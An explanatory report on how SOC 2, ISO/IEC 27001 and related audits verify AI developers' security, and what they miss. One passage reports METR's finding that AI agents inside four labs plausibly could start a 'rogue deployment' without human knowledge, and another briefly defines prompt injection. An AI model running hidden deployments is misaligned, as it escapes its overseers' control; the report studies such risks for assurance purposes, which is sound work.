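# Independent Security Certification of Organisations as a Way to Verify AI Developers

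## What an independent security audit of an organisation is

In an independent security audit of an organisation, an outsider with privileged access examines the rules and technical measures that protect the organisation's information. The auditor compares them with published requirements and issues a report or a certificate. Customers, business partners and regulators rely on that document because they cannot inspect the organisation themselves. Cloud companies and payroll processors routinely buy such audits, as do AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, for example, holds the two best-known results: a SOC 2 report, which an accountant writes, and a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001.

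Much of what outsiders would like to know about a company's security is confidential, often for good reason, since a full account of its defences would help a thief. AI developers have further reasons for secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon, and that a fuller description of a model's safeguards could help people break them. Even if the confidential material were published, much of it would need an expert to interpret it. Still, a company's own word is not reliable, and the paper says outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework". The usual solution, in finance for instance, is to let an independent expert see the confidential material and let everyone else see the expert's conclusion.

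A customer could also ask the provider about its security. Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young acknowledges in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) that providers often send out lists of their security measures or sheets of frequently asked questions. But each provider describes itself in its own way and chooses its own standard, so a customer cannot tell whether the description is complete or whether the measures are good enough. In an independent audit, someone outside the provider checks its measures against a common standard.

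### The parties, and one small example

The organisation's management runs the security measures, describes them in writing and signs a statement that the description is accurate. Management also chooses the audit's scope, meaning the systems, sites, teams and suppliers it covers. The auditor examines the description and the measures and writes a conclusion. The reader is whoever relies on that conclusion, typically a customer deciding whether to give the organisation its data.

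METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a complete example of an audit report and is available on METR's website. Insight Assurance, a firm in Tampa, Florida, audited METR, a nonprofit of about thirty people that tests AI models for catastrophic risks. METR holds other people's secrets, sometimes including the existence of a developer's unreleased model, so its partners have an interest in how it protects them.

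When an employee leaves METR, her accounts should stop working. This is an example of a *criterion*, a published requirement against which an auditor judges an organisation. Criterion CC6.2 in a list from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires an organisation to remove a user's credentials once that user is no longer authorised to use the system. The AICPA does not specify how. METR uses a checklist that staff complete for every departure, with a three-day limit for closing the accounts. The checklist is a *control*, which is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. Another control under the same criterion is a quarterly review of everyone's access, which should detect any accounts that staff failed to close when someone left.

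*Evidence* is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. To find out whether the checklist works, an auditor could compare each leaving date on the personnel department's list of leavers with the date that person's accounts were closed. The *opinion* is the auditor's formal conclusion about all the controls in the report together. METR's checklist is one of dozens of these controls.

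METR's report is a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls on a single date, 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance concluded that the controls would work if people followed them. A Type 2 report would also cover whether people did follow them over a period. METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services, and Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's physical security. It assumed that Amazon's controls work.

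### Attestation, certification and testing

A company that passes such an audit is often called "certified", but accountants object to the word. SOC 2 is an *attestation*, in which management makes a statement about its controls and an independent accountant gives an opinion on it. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that "SOC 2 is not a certification", because the scope of audits varies. An audit may cover security alone, or add any of availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly). Two companies with the same badge may therefore have had quite different examinations, and readers can only tell from the report itself.

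An accountant's opinion also takes several forms. The rules appear in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for auditing things other than past financial accounts. An auditor who finds a serious problem writes a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" that problem, or an adverse opinion if the problem affects the whole of what was audited. An auditor who could not get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion.

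*Certification* in the strict sense ends with a decision to issue or refuse a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a certification body makes that decision after examining how an organisation manages its information security. The better certification bodies are accredited, which means an oversight body has formally recognised them as competent and impartial.

The difference affects what outsiders can read. Anyone can view the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which contains little information, on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report, a Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, is more informative, but only customers who log in can read it there. Visitors to Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, which also carries OpenAI's material, must first accept a binding confidentiality agreement. OpenAI uses the terms loosely, referring to "SOC 2 Type II certification audits" in a list of security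 measures it publishes for customers. Since both kinds of audit end in a formal outcome that outsiders rely on, "organisation-level certification" is a convenient name for the two together, although a SOC 2 report is an opinion.

The same list has a separate entry for penetration testing, which OpenAI commissions or carries out at least once a year. In a penetration test, people with permission to attack a system try to break in. They may find a hole that an auditor working from a checklist would miss. But a failed attack shows only that these testers could not get in with the time they had, and it reveals little about whether the company routinely closes the accounts of departing employees. Audits and penetration tests overlap somewhat, because regular penetration tests can be among the measures an auditor examines. METR counts regular penetration tests among its security commitments.

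Testing an AI model differs even more from a security audit, because it examines the model and how it behaves. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. An auditor could complete every access checklist at all four companies without learning whether agents could do this.

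### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer one of two degrees of confidence, and both leave some risk that the auditor will approve a statement that is materially false. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text calls this "engagement risk" and breaks it into parts. The statement may be of a kind that is easy to get wrong, the organisation's own checks may fail to catch the error, and the auditor's procedures may miss it too. The auditor directly influences only the last part, by looking harder.

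For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk to an acceptably low level. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, relying more on questions to staff, using smaller samples and perhaps not testing controls. In the case of the departing employee, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the head of operations how leavers lose their access and read the policy, but would want to see records before giving reasonable assurance.

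With reasonable assurance, the auditor's conclusion is a positive statement, for example that the controls meet the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise. An auditor who had done very little work could truthfully say this, which is presumably why the standard requires the auditor to summarise the work and to warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from raising the reader's confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance.

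A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance, which Pawlicki points out is the same level as an audit of a company's financial statements. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), an American body affiliated with the AICPA, describes this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". Nobody attaches a number to it, and under ISAE 3000 the level ordinarily cannot be quantified. This makes it hard for a reader to judge how much a clean report should change their estimate of the odds of a break-in.

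The phrase "reasonable assurance" occurs at two levels in a SOC 2 opinion. In METR's case, Insight Assurance sought reasonable assurance about the design of the controls, and the controls are themselves meant to give reasonable assurance that METR keeps its security commitments. METR can therefore suffer a breach even if the auditor is right. People make mistakes and find ways round controls, as the auditor acknowledges in its statement of limitations, and conditions change after the date of the opinion.

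### Where SOC 2 came from

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. When companies began to hand their accounts to outside firms, their auditors could no longer see the systems that produced the figures. UWCISA's *The Welcome End of SAS 70* (2011) recounts how reports under Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) addressed this problem. The standard had been the source of guidance since 1992, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010). Companies then used it for purposes it did not suit. SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16*, written for lawyers who draft technology contracts, begins by explaining that SAS 70 was "not a security or privacy standard". Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16), which replaced it in June 2011, did not meet that need either, since it also dealt with controls that matter to a customer's financial statements.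 Halterman's article presents the AICPA's new family of reports as the remedy. SOC 1 kept the financial purpose. SOC 2 covered security and related subjects, with its own criteria and enough detail for a knowledgeable customer, while SOC 3 offered a short version that a company could post on its website.

The AICPA's standards board changed the rules for auditors again in April 2016, when it issued SSAE 18. This replaced nearly all the existing attestation standards for reports dated from 1 May 2017. Its central parts are based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Issuance of attestation standards completes clarity project* (2016), so the international definitions of assurance are a fair guide to the American ones. The board has since drafted another revision, which, if adopted, would generally take effect no earlier than June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's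 *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Unlike SOC 2, which applies an accountant's method to a new subject, ISO/IEC 27001 was about security from the start. It grew out of BS 7799, a British standard for managing information security, and first appeared in 2005. OpenAI's certificate refers to the 2022 edition.

### Three claims about an AI developer

People who ask whether they can trust an AI developer may have any of these claims in mind:

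- The developer's security controls work. Outsiders cannot steal its data or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and employees can reach only what their jobs require.
- The developer follows its safety framework, the policy it has published on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.
- The developer's models are safe.

A security audit assesses the claim about security controls against the applicable criteria, for the systems in its scope. It does not assess the other two claims. Brundage and colleagues treat information security as one of four risk areas that an audit of an AI developer should cover. The other three are deliberate misuse of the models, unintended model behaviour, and wider social harms such as addiction.

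The claims are related. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so poor security can undo good safety work. But good security cannot replace that work. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still skip a test it had promised in its framework. It could also keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model, because the framework required too little.

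Checking the claim about the safety framework requires a *compliance review*, in which an outsider compares what the developer did with what it committed to do. Finding out whether the models are safe requires testing them and scrutinising the developer's reasoning about risk. METR (2026) did some of this scrutiny for Anthropic when it reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. A few months earlier, METR had itself undergone a SOC 2 audit by Insight Assurance. The auditor's opinion gives developers some reason to trust METR's evaluation platform with confidential material. The accountants did not assess whether METR judges a model's risks correctly, which would require people who understand models.

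## The standards an organisation is measured against, and the scope of the audit

Insight Assurance's opinion on METR depended partly on two choices made before the audit began, which were the list of requirements to use and the METR systems to examine. The list was the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which include the rule about departing employees. A stricter list or a wider choice of systems might have led to a different opinion.

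### The Trust Services Criteria

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) groups the criteria into five categories:

- *Security* is the protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage.
- *Availability* means that people can reach the service and its data when they need them. The category sets no minimum level of performance.
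- *Processing integrity* means that the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- *Confidentiality* is the protection of whatever the organisation has designated as confidential, which may include trade secrets, from its creation to its disposal.
- *Privacy* applies only to personal information and concerns how the organisation collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of it.

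Every SOC 2 audit has to cover the security criteria, because they are also the *common criteria*, which apply to all five categories. An auditor reporting on availability must therefore assess everything a security report requires, plus three criteria specific to availability. *SOC 2 FAQs*, a page from the accounting firm Baker Tilly, lists security as the minimum for any SOC 2 report. The AICPA's own text lets an auditor report on any category alone, but this makes little practical difference.

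Seventeen of the 33 common criteria come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint venture of American accounting and auditing bodies. COSO publishes a general model of how a company controls its own affairs. The model's principles have little to do with computers and cover matters such as the integrity of managers, the independence of the board and risk assessment. The AICPA adopted these principles and added criteria on system access, operations and changes, and on risks from suppliers and business disruption. A SOC 2 report on a software company therefore typically has entries on codes of conduct and staff appraisals as well as firewalls.

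The criteria set required outcomes, and the organisation writes its own controls to meet them. The AICPA's document does not define the controls, as Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. Under each criterion it lists *points of focus*, which are characteristics that a good set of controls would usually have. For example, one point of focus for the criterion on user credentials is a periodic review of who has access, and METR's quarterly review fits it. Points of focus are only an aid to judgement. Management may adapt them, and the AICPA's text does not require anyone to assess whether the controls address each one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. When the AICPA last updated the document, in 2022, it revised the points of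 focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022).

The criteria are flexible because a nonprofit of thirty people and a cloud company with a hundred thousand employees cannot sensibly run the same controls, and because a rule that names a particular technology soon goes out of date. METR, for example, gives itself three days to close a leaver's accounts. Another company might allow one hour or a week, and an auditor could find any of these suitable. An auditor should refuse to accept ninety days, but the criterion contains no number that would settle a dispute. The drawback is that readers can't tell which limit a company chose without opening the report.

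### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 also lets the organisation choose its controls, but auditors instead examine its *information security management system*, meaning the arrangements by which it identifies its security risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it has done so. The standard's requirements for this system are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

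The clause on planning sets out the central procedure. The organisation first assesses its risks using a method it has defined itself. It decides whether to reduce each risk, avoid it, share it with somebody else or accept it, and works out which controls that treatment needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls in the 2022 edition, to make sure it has not overlooked anything. One control in the list is that the organisation should grant, review and remove access rights in line with its own policy. As with SOC 2, the organisation sets its own time limit for closing a leaver's account.

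The result is the *Statement of Applicability*. It lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, gives the reason for each, records whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any Annex A control. A company that writes all its own software, for example, can leave out the control on outsourced development. For an outsider, this is probably the most informative document the process produces, because it shows which controls the organisation chose to leave out. Companies usually keep it confidential, and the certificate normally cites only its version or date.

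A certification body conducts the initial audit in two stages. It first reviews the documents and checks whether the organisation is ready, then assesses whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. The body returns at least once a year for a *surveillance audit* of part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, by contrast, describes a period that has already ended, and its readers expect a new one about once a year.

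The standard concerns how an organisation manages risk, so it does not limit how much risk the organisation may accept. Suppose an AI developer concludes that it cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. The developer could still conform if it assessed this risk by its own method and the responsible manager formally accepted the remaining risk. An auditor might object that the decision contradicted the developer's own rules for accepting risk, but could not object simply that the weights were too easy to steal.

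### Prescribed controls: NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP

The American government takes a more prescriptive approach. Special Publication 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls. NIST also publishes three selections from it, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency rates its system and starts from the corresponding baseline. It may adjust the baseline but must document why.

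The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the NIST catalogue to cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Its moderate baseline has more than three hundred entries. The entry on departing staff requires an organisation to disable their access within a set time, but NIST doesn't specify how long. FedRAMP sets a limit in hours for cloud providers, so METR's three days would fail. An independent assessor tests the provider against the baseline.

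Two providers with the same FedRAMP authorisation have therefore met much the same list of demands, which can't be assumed of two companies with SOC 2 reports. Meeting these demands takes a great deal of paperwork, some of it about measures that add little to the security of a particular system. FedRAMP has moved away from this model to some extent. In 2025 it began to pilot a route called 20x, in which a provider demonstrates a shorter list of security outcomes, with automatic checks where possible.

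A company can also combine the two approaches. Baker Tilly describes a *SOC 2+* report, in which the auditor assesses the company against both the Trust Services Criteria and an outside framework such as SP 800-53. A reader who wants an AI developer held to firmer requirements could ask for one. But even a long list of prescribed controls applies only inside a boundary that somebody has drawn, in FedRAMP as well as in SOC 2.

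### How a company draws the boundary

The boundary of a SOC 2 audit is set in the *system description*, which management writes and the auditor checks. It covers the service, the company's promises to customers, and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind the service. Management has a lot of freedom in setting the boundary, since according to the AICPA's text the criteria can apply to an entire organisation, a division, a single function or a particular type of information.

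Suppliers are one large gap in what an audit covers. A company that relies on another firm for part of its service can choose the *inclusive method*, which includes the supplier's controls in the audit, or the *carve-out method*, which leaves them out. METR's treatment of Amazon is a carve-out. Under a carve-out, the description should list the controls the company expects the supplier to run, and the auditor's opinion assumes that the supplier runs them. The audit still covers the company's own supervision of the supplier. To check the rest, a reader needs the supplier's report, which may leave out that supplier's own suppliers. Carve-outs are common because a firm like Amazon will not open its data centres to every customer's auditor. But if an AI developer trains its models in rented data centres, a carve-out can leave the physical protection of the weights out of the report.

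The other gap concerns customers, because many controls work only if the customer does something too. The description lists these tasks as *complementary user entity controls*. For example, a provider does not know when a customer's employee resigns, so the customer has to remove that person's account or tell the provider. Similarly, a business that builds on a developer's model receives a secret access key and must keep it out of its public code. If the business exposes the key and a stranger uses it to run up a bill or read stored data, the provider's clean report was still correct.

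An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate states its scope in a line or two, which may name particular services, offices or departments. The standard requires the organisation to consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it, but does not require the scope to include all of those outside activities.

### Two developers with clean reports

Two imaginary AI developers each sell a chatbot and let other businesses' software send requests to their models. Each holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a clean opinion on security and confidentiality, covering the same twelve months and issued by the same auditor. The only difference is in their system descriptions.

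| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, business service and customer data | In scope | In scope |
| Servers that run released models | In scope | In scope |
| Cluster of computers that trains new models | Out of scope | In scope |
| Storage for the weights of unreleased models | Out of scope | In scope |
| Auditor's opinion | Clean | Clean |

At each company, an engineer leaves after the period has begun. The company promptly closes her accounts on the customer-facing systems but forgets her account on the training cluster. Four months later, a thief uses her old password to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

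The two companies display identical badges on their websites, but only Developer B's auditor could find the forgotten account. At Developer A, the auditor compares the list of leavers with the accounts on the systems in the description. The forgotten account is not on any of those systems, so the auditor finds nothing wrong and gives a clean opinion, which is accurate. At Developer B, the forgotten account is among the records from which the auditor selects cases to test. The auditor may still miss it, since auditors usually test a sample, but the failure might appear in the report.

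The report on Developer A provides a little evidence about the security of its weights. The servers that handle customer requests are in scope, and they hold copies of the released models' weights. If the whole company uses one login system and one procedure for leavers, testing that procedure on the customer-facing side also provides some evidence about the research side. But a reader could not rely on this without knowing how the company is organised, and research teams often have separate systems and looser rules so that they can work faster.

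Developer B's report is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Many of the Trust Services Criteria require controls that meet "the entity's objectives". The AICPA's text explains that in a SOC 2 audit these objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements for how the system should function. Customers typically want the provider to promise to protect their data, but the weights belong to the developer. If Developer B has promised nothing about the weights, its auditor could judge the controls on the training cluster mainly by whether they protect customers' data. A control can be good enough for that purpose and still be too weak to stop somebody trying to steal the model.

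Developer B has at least two ways around this problem. It could designate the weights as confidential and publicly commit to protecting them. Under the AICPA's text, a company's commitments include its public statements, and confidential information can include intellectual property. Alternatively, it could commission a *SOC for Cybersecurity* examination, which applies the same criteria to an organisation's cybersecurity risk management and measures the controls against the organisation's own cybersecurity objectives. Customers rarely ask for this examination, but it seems the better fit for an asset whose theft would harm the public more than it would harm any customer.

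### ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike the standards described so far, which cover information in general, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is specific to AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, with requirements for an *AI management system* in Clauses 4 to 10 and a reference list of controls in Annex A. An organisation must, among other things, assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, assign responsibility for those systems, and review how well its arrangements work. An auditor checks that the organisation has such procedures and follows them.

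A certificate therefore concerns how an organisation manages AI, and does not show whether any particular AI system is safe. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) make this point in *CEDAR-42001* about AI systems that control physical machines. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions that an auditor could ask, and argue that the answers do not establish that the machines are technically safe or secure. The same failure to meet a clause might reflect a weakness in the sensors, the decision-making software or the people who supervise it.

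Their main example is an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then automatically began to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. It had lost track of her, its software selected the wrong response to a situation that nobody had anticipated, and remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated and reported the accident. An audit of the management system might well have found the poor reporting, but only testing the taxi could have shown in advance that it would drive on with a person beneath it.

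Surve and colleagues also tried their method on an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. In the audit, 89.9% of items conformed to the standard. Only 34.3% of the conforming items counted as high assurance, which depends partly on whether the company monitors and improves a practice. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the researchers invented the company and designed the scoring, these figures don't indicate how often real certified organisations have weak practices. They do show how an organisation could pass nearly every item while many of its practices remain immature.

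### The AI Controls Matrix

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released a more detailed set of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. It contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Most of the areas extend the Alliance's older list for cloud services, and one deals with the security of models. For each control, the matrix indicates who should be responsible, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer or the company that builds an application on the model. Assigning responsibility in this way addresses a weakness of carve-outs, where each firm can assume that another is handling a risk.

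An assessment against the matrix shows which of these controls a company has. The value of that finding depends heavily on who did the assessing. At the lowest level of the Alliance's public registry, a company can enter its own answers to a questionnaire, which follow a common format but are self-reported. The higher levels involve an outside auditor, but the audit still only establishes whether the controls exist and operate. A developer might have a control that requires it to test a model against attacks before release, and run the test every time, yet still have a model that is easy to attack.

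### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 goes furthest towards testing the AI itself. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works on insurance for AI, and applies to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calls it "the reference standard for AI agents" and credits it to a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders, though Schellman has an interest in praising the standard because it sells the audits. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the standard changes every quarter to keep up with new capabilities and incidents, and draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act.

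In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent-based product it had developed. KPMG (2026) reports that the product went through more than 900 technical tests. These included tests for two problems that an auditor would not find by only reading policies. Some looked for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Others tried *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent follow them.

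KPMG had also recently obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Its AIUC-1 certificate covers only one product, aIQ Capture, so KPMG's other AI tools would need their own tests. Even for aIQ Capture, the 900 tests are a sample of what users and attackers might try, and a later version may behave differently. Quarterly updates help keep AIUC-1 relevant, but certificates issued on different dates may be based on different requirements. Because AIUC-1 certifies the agent, a product built on another company's model could pass without anyone examining how that company trains its models or guards its weights.

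In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's online guide *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes their new offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch is expected in early 2027.

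Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for a company deciding whether to let an agent read its files, because SOC 2 covers how the provider handles data and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does with its access. But "business risk" is narrower than the severe risks that concern governments. A customer wants to know whether an agent will leak its records or give its clients false information, and has much less reason to pay for an inquiry into whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon.

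### The missing AI criteria in SOC 2

The AICPA had a reason to look for a partner, because SOC 2 contained no criteria specific to AI, as the Cloud Security Alliance observed in August 2026. Auditors of AI companies therefore had to decide for themselves what to examine, and two clean reports could be based on different tests. One auditor might check how a company screens its training data for deliberate corruption, because the company had written a control about it. Another auditor might check only logins, backups and software changes at a similar company that had no such control, and reach the same opinion.

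The Alliance promotes its own matrix as a remedy, so it gains if people find SOC 2 inadequate. Its observation is still accurate for the current criteria, which date from 2017, but its statement that the AICPA had no draft on the subject is out of date. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revised criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI topics in the draft: governance, model monitoring, manipulation through prompts, data poisoning, disclosure that an output came from AI, training data management, and risks from automated decisions. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Most reports under the new criteria would therefore appear in 2028 or later.

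The draft may not do much to make reports comparable. Umesh describes the AI topics as new points of focus, and current rules don't require an auditor to assess whether a company's controls address each one. Unless the AICPA changes that rule too, one company could write controls for data poisoning, another could decide that the topic was not relevant to its service, and both could receive clean opinions. Still, an auditor who saw the topic on the new list would have a reason to ask about it, and management would have to answer. The draft also adds and removes some criteria, which bind the auditor in a way that points of focus do not, but Umesh does not connect those changes with AI.

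The lack of AI criteria matters less for the theft of model weights than the Alliance's complaint might suggest. Weights are files, so the existing criteria on access, monitoring and changes apply to them as they do to a customer database, provided the systems that hold them are in scope. The lack matters more for questions about how a model behaves, such as whether hidden instructions in an email can make it act against its user, because none of the 2017 criteria were written for such cases.

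Developer A would therefore gain little from a longer list of AI topics, because its training cluster would remain outside the audit. A change to the rules for system descriptions could do more. The AICPA is revising those too, and asked for comments in November 2026, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). If the final rules required an AI developer to name the major systems it had left out, a customer could tell Developer A from Developer B by reading the description.

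## How auditors test controls over a period

Developer B included the storage for its unreleased model weights in the audit. How much a reader can learn from a clean report about the security of those weights depends on what the auditor did there, above all on how many records the auditor examined.

A Type 1 report like METR's covers only the design of controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges the controls' *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether they worked as designed throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, does not accept a report on a supplier as evidence that its controls work in practice unless the report includes tests of those controls. This rule is in *AS 2201*, the Board's standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. AS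 2201 does not govern SOC 2, but it is a fair guide because auditors test controls in much the same way for both.

### From management's description to the auditor's plan

Suppose Developer B's audit covers January to December, and the company has publicly committed to protecting its weights. Under one of its controls, the head of a research team must approve a request in a ticket before anyone receives access to the weights. Permissions are short-lived and staff have to ask again for each new project, so the company grants access 2,000 times in the year.

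The examination begins with management's *assertion*, a signed statement based on management's own evaluation of the controls against the criteria. MNCPA, the Minnesota society of accountants, distinguishes this from a direct examination, in which the accountant evaluates the controls. A SOC 2 assertion covers the system description, the design of the controls and their operating effectiveness (Blanco-Best, 2022). Developer B's managers therefore sign a statement that the approval rule existed, that it was sensible and that people followed it all year.

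Next, the auditor decides where things are most likely to go wrong. The PCAOB divides the risk of a control into the chance that it does not work and the chance that its failure would lead to a serious weakness. Its risk factors include how often the control operates, whether it relies on a person or a program, how much judgement it takes, and whether the people who run it have changed. Developer B's approval rule is high-risk on most of these factors. It operates 2,000 times a year and depends on busy research heads, and a single failure could expose the company's most valuable files. The annual revision of the security policy carries less risk, so the auditor can accept less evidence about it.

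An auditor of financial controls may skip controls that duplicate others. The PCAOB wants these auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that a company cannot predict them. A SOC 2 auditor has less freedom to skip controls, because a Type 2 report describes the tests and results for the controls management relies on to meet the criteria, but the auditor still decides how thoroughly to test each one.

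Before testing in bulk, the auditor usually does a *walkthrough*. At Developer B this means following one request from the researcher's ticket to the change in the storage system's permissions, and asking staff at each step what they do and why. This can expose a badly designed control, such as one that lets research heads approve their own requests. Under AS 2201, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design, so for a Type 1 report most of the work on this control would end here.

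### Four ways to test a control

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- *Inquiry* is asking people. The auditor asks a research head how she decides who may have access to the weights.
- *Observation* is watching the control operate. The auditor sits beside her while she handles the morning's requests.
- *Inspection* is examining records. The auditor opens the ticket for a past grant and checks who approved it, and whether the approval came before the access.
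- *Reperformance* is carrying out the control again independently. The auditor takes an old request, applies the company's rules to it and compares the result with the decision the research head made.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The AICPA also requires auditors of service organisations to combine inquiry with inspection, observation or reperformance, as quoted by Linford & Co, an accounting firm that performs SOC examinations. People describe a procedure as they believe it works, or as they want the auditor to believe it works. Observation is better, but it covers only the time the auditor is present, and most people are careful when someone is watching. Inspection can cover the whole year, which is why so much of a Type 2 examination consists of looking at tickets. But a ticket shows only that a research head clicked "approve", and she may not have read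 the request. Only reperformance gives the auditor much chance of noticing that.

The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it is effective because they found no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, twelve months without a known theft would not be evidence that Developer B's approval rule worked. Nobody may have tried to steal the weights, or somebody may have succeeded without the company noticing.

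Sometimes a program enforces the rule, for instance when the storage system refuses any request that lacks an approved ticket. Because a program applies a rule more consistently than a person does, the auditor can learn a good deal by submitting one request without approval and seeing the system refuse it. If the program has not changed since and the company controls program changes well, the PCAOB allows an auditor of financial controls to carry the result over to the next year. But the program relies on a list of people who may approve requests, and anyone able to add a name to that list can get round the control.

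### Choosing what to look at

Developer B's rule depends on people, so the auditor inspects the records of some of the 2,000 grants. The US Government Accountability Office covers this kind of work in detail in its manual for financial audits of federal agencies (GAO, 2026). It tells auditors to begin by defining what counts as a failure and which items make up the population, and to check that the list of those items is complete.

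Completeness is easy to get wrong. To test access approvals, the auditor has to start from the storage system's own record of who received access and then look for the matching ticket. The ticketing system is the obvious place to find approvals, but a sample of 25 approved tickets could never include a grant that nobody approved, because that grant would have no ticket.

The result also depends on which grants the auditor treats as one population. GAO allows auditors to treat several locations as one population if their controls are parts of a single overall system. Suppose Developer B makes 40,000 grants of access a year across all its systems under one procedure, and 2,000 of them (5%) are for model weights. A sample of 25 from the 40,000 would contain one or two grants for weights on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. The auditor could then truthfully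 report that the company's access control works without having examined any grant of access to the weights.

Linford & Co describes four ways to select a sample. The auditor can use random numbers, take items at a regular interval (every eightieth grant would yield 25), pick items haphazardly while trying to avoid bias, or take a block such as the five most recent. GAO accepts random selection for control tests, and regular intervals where appropriate. Other rules leave more to the auditor's judgement. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the regulator PCAOB, covers both statistical and nonstatistical samples. A haphazard sample may well be good enough in practice, but the auditor cannot use it to justify a confidence level.

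The sample size depends on the failure rate the auditor can tolerate, the number of failures they expect and the level of confidence they want. GAO uses a tolerable rate of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, which requires 45 items with no failures. An auditor who expects failures must test 78 items to allow for one, or 105 to allow for two. If the company can't produce the evidence for an item, the auditor ordinarily counts it as a failure, which removes the incentive to withhold evidence of failures.

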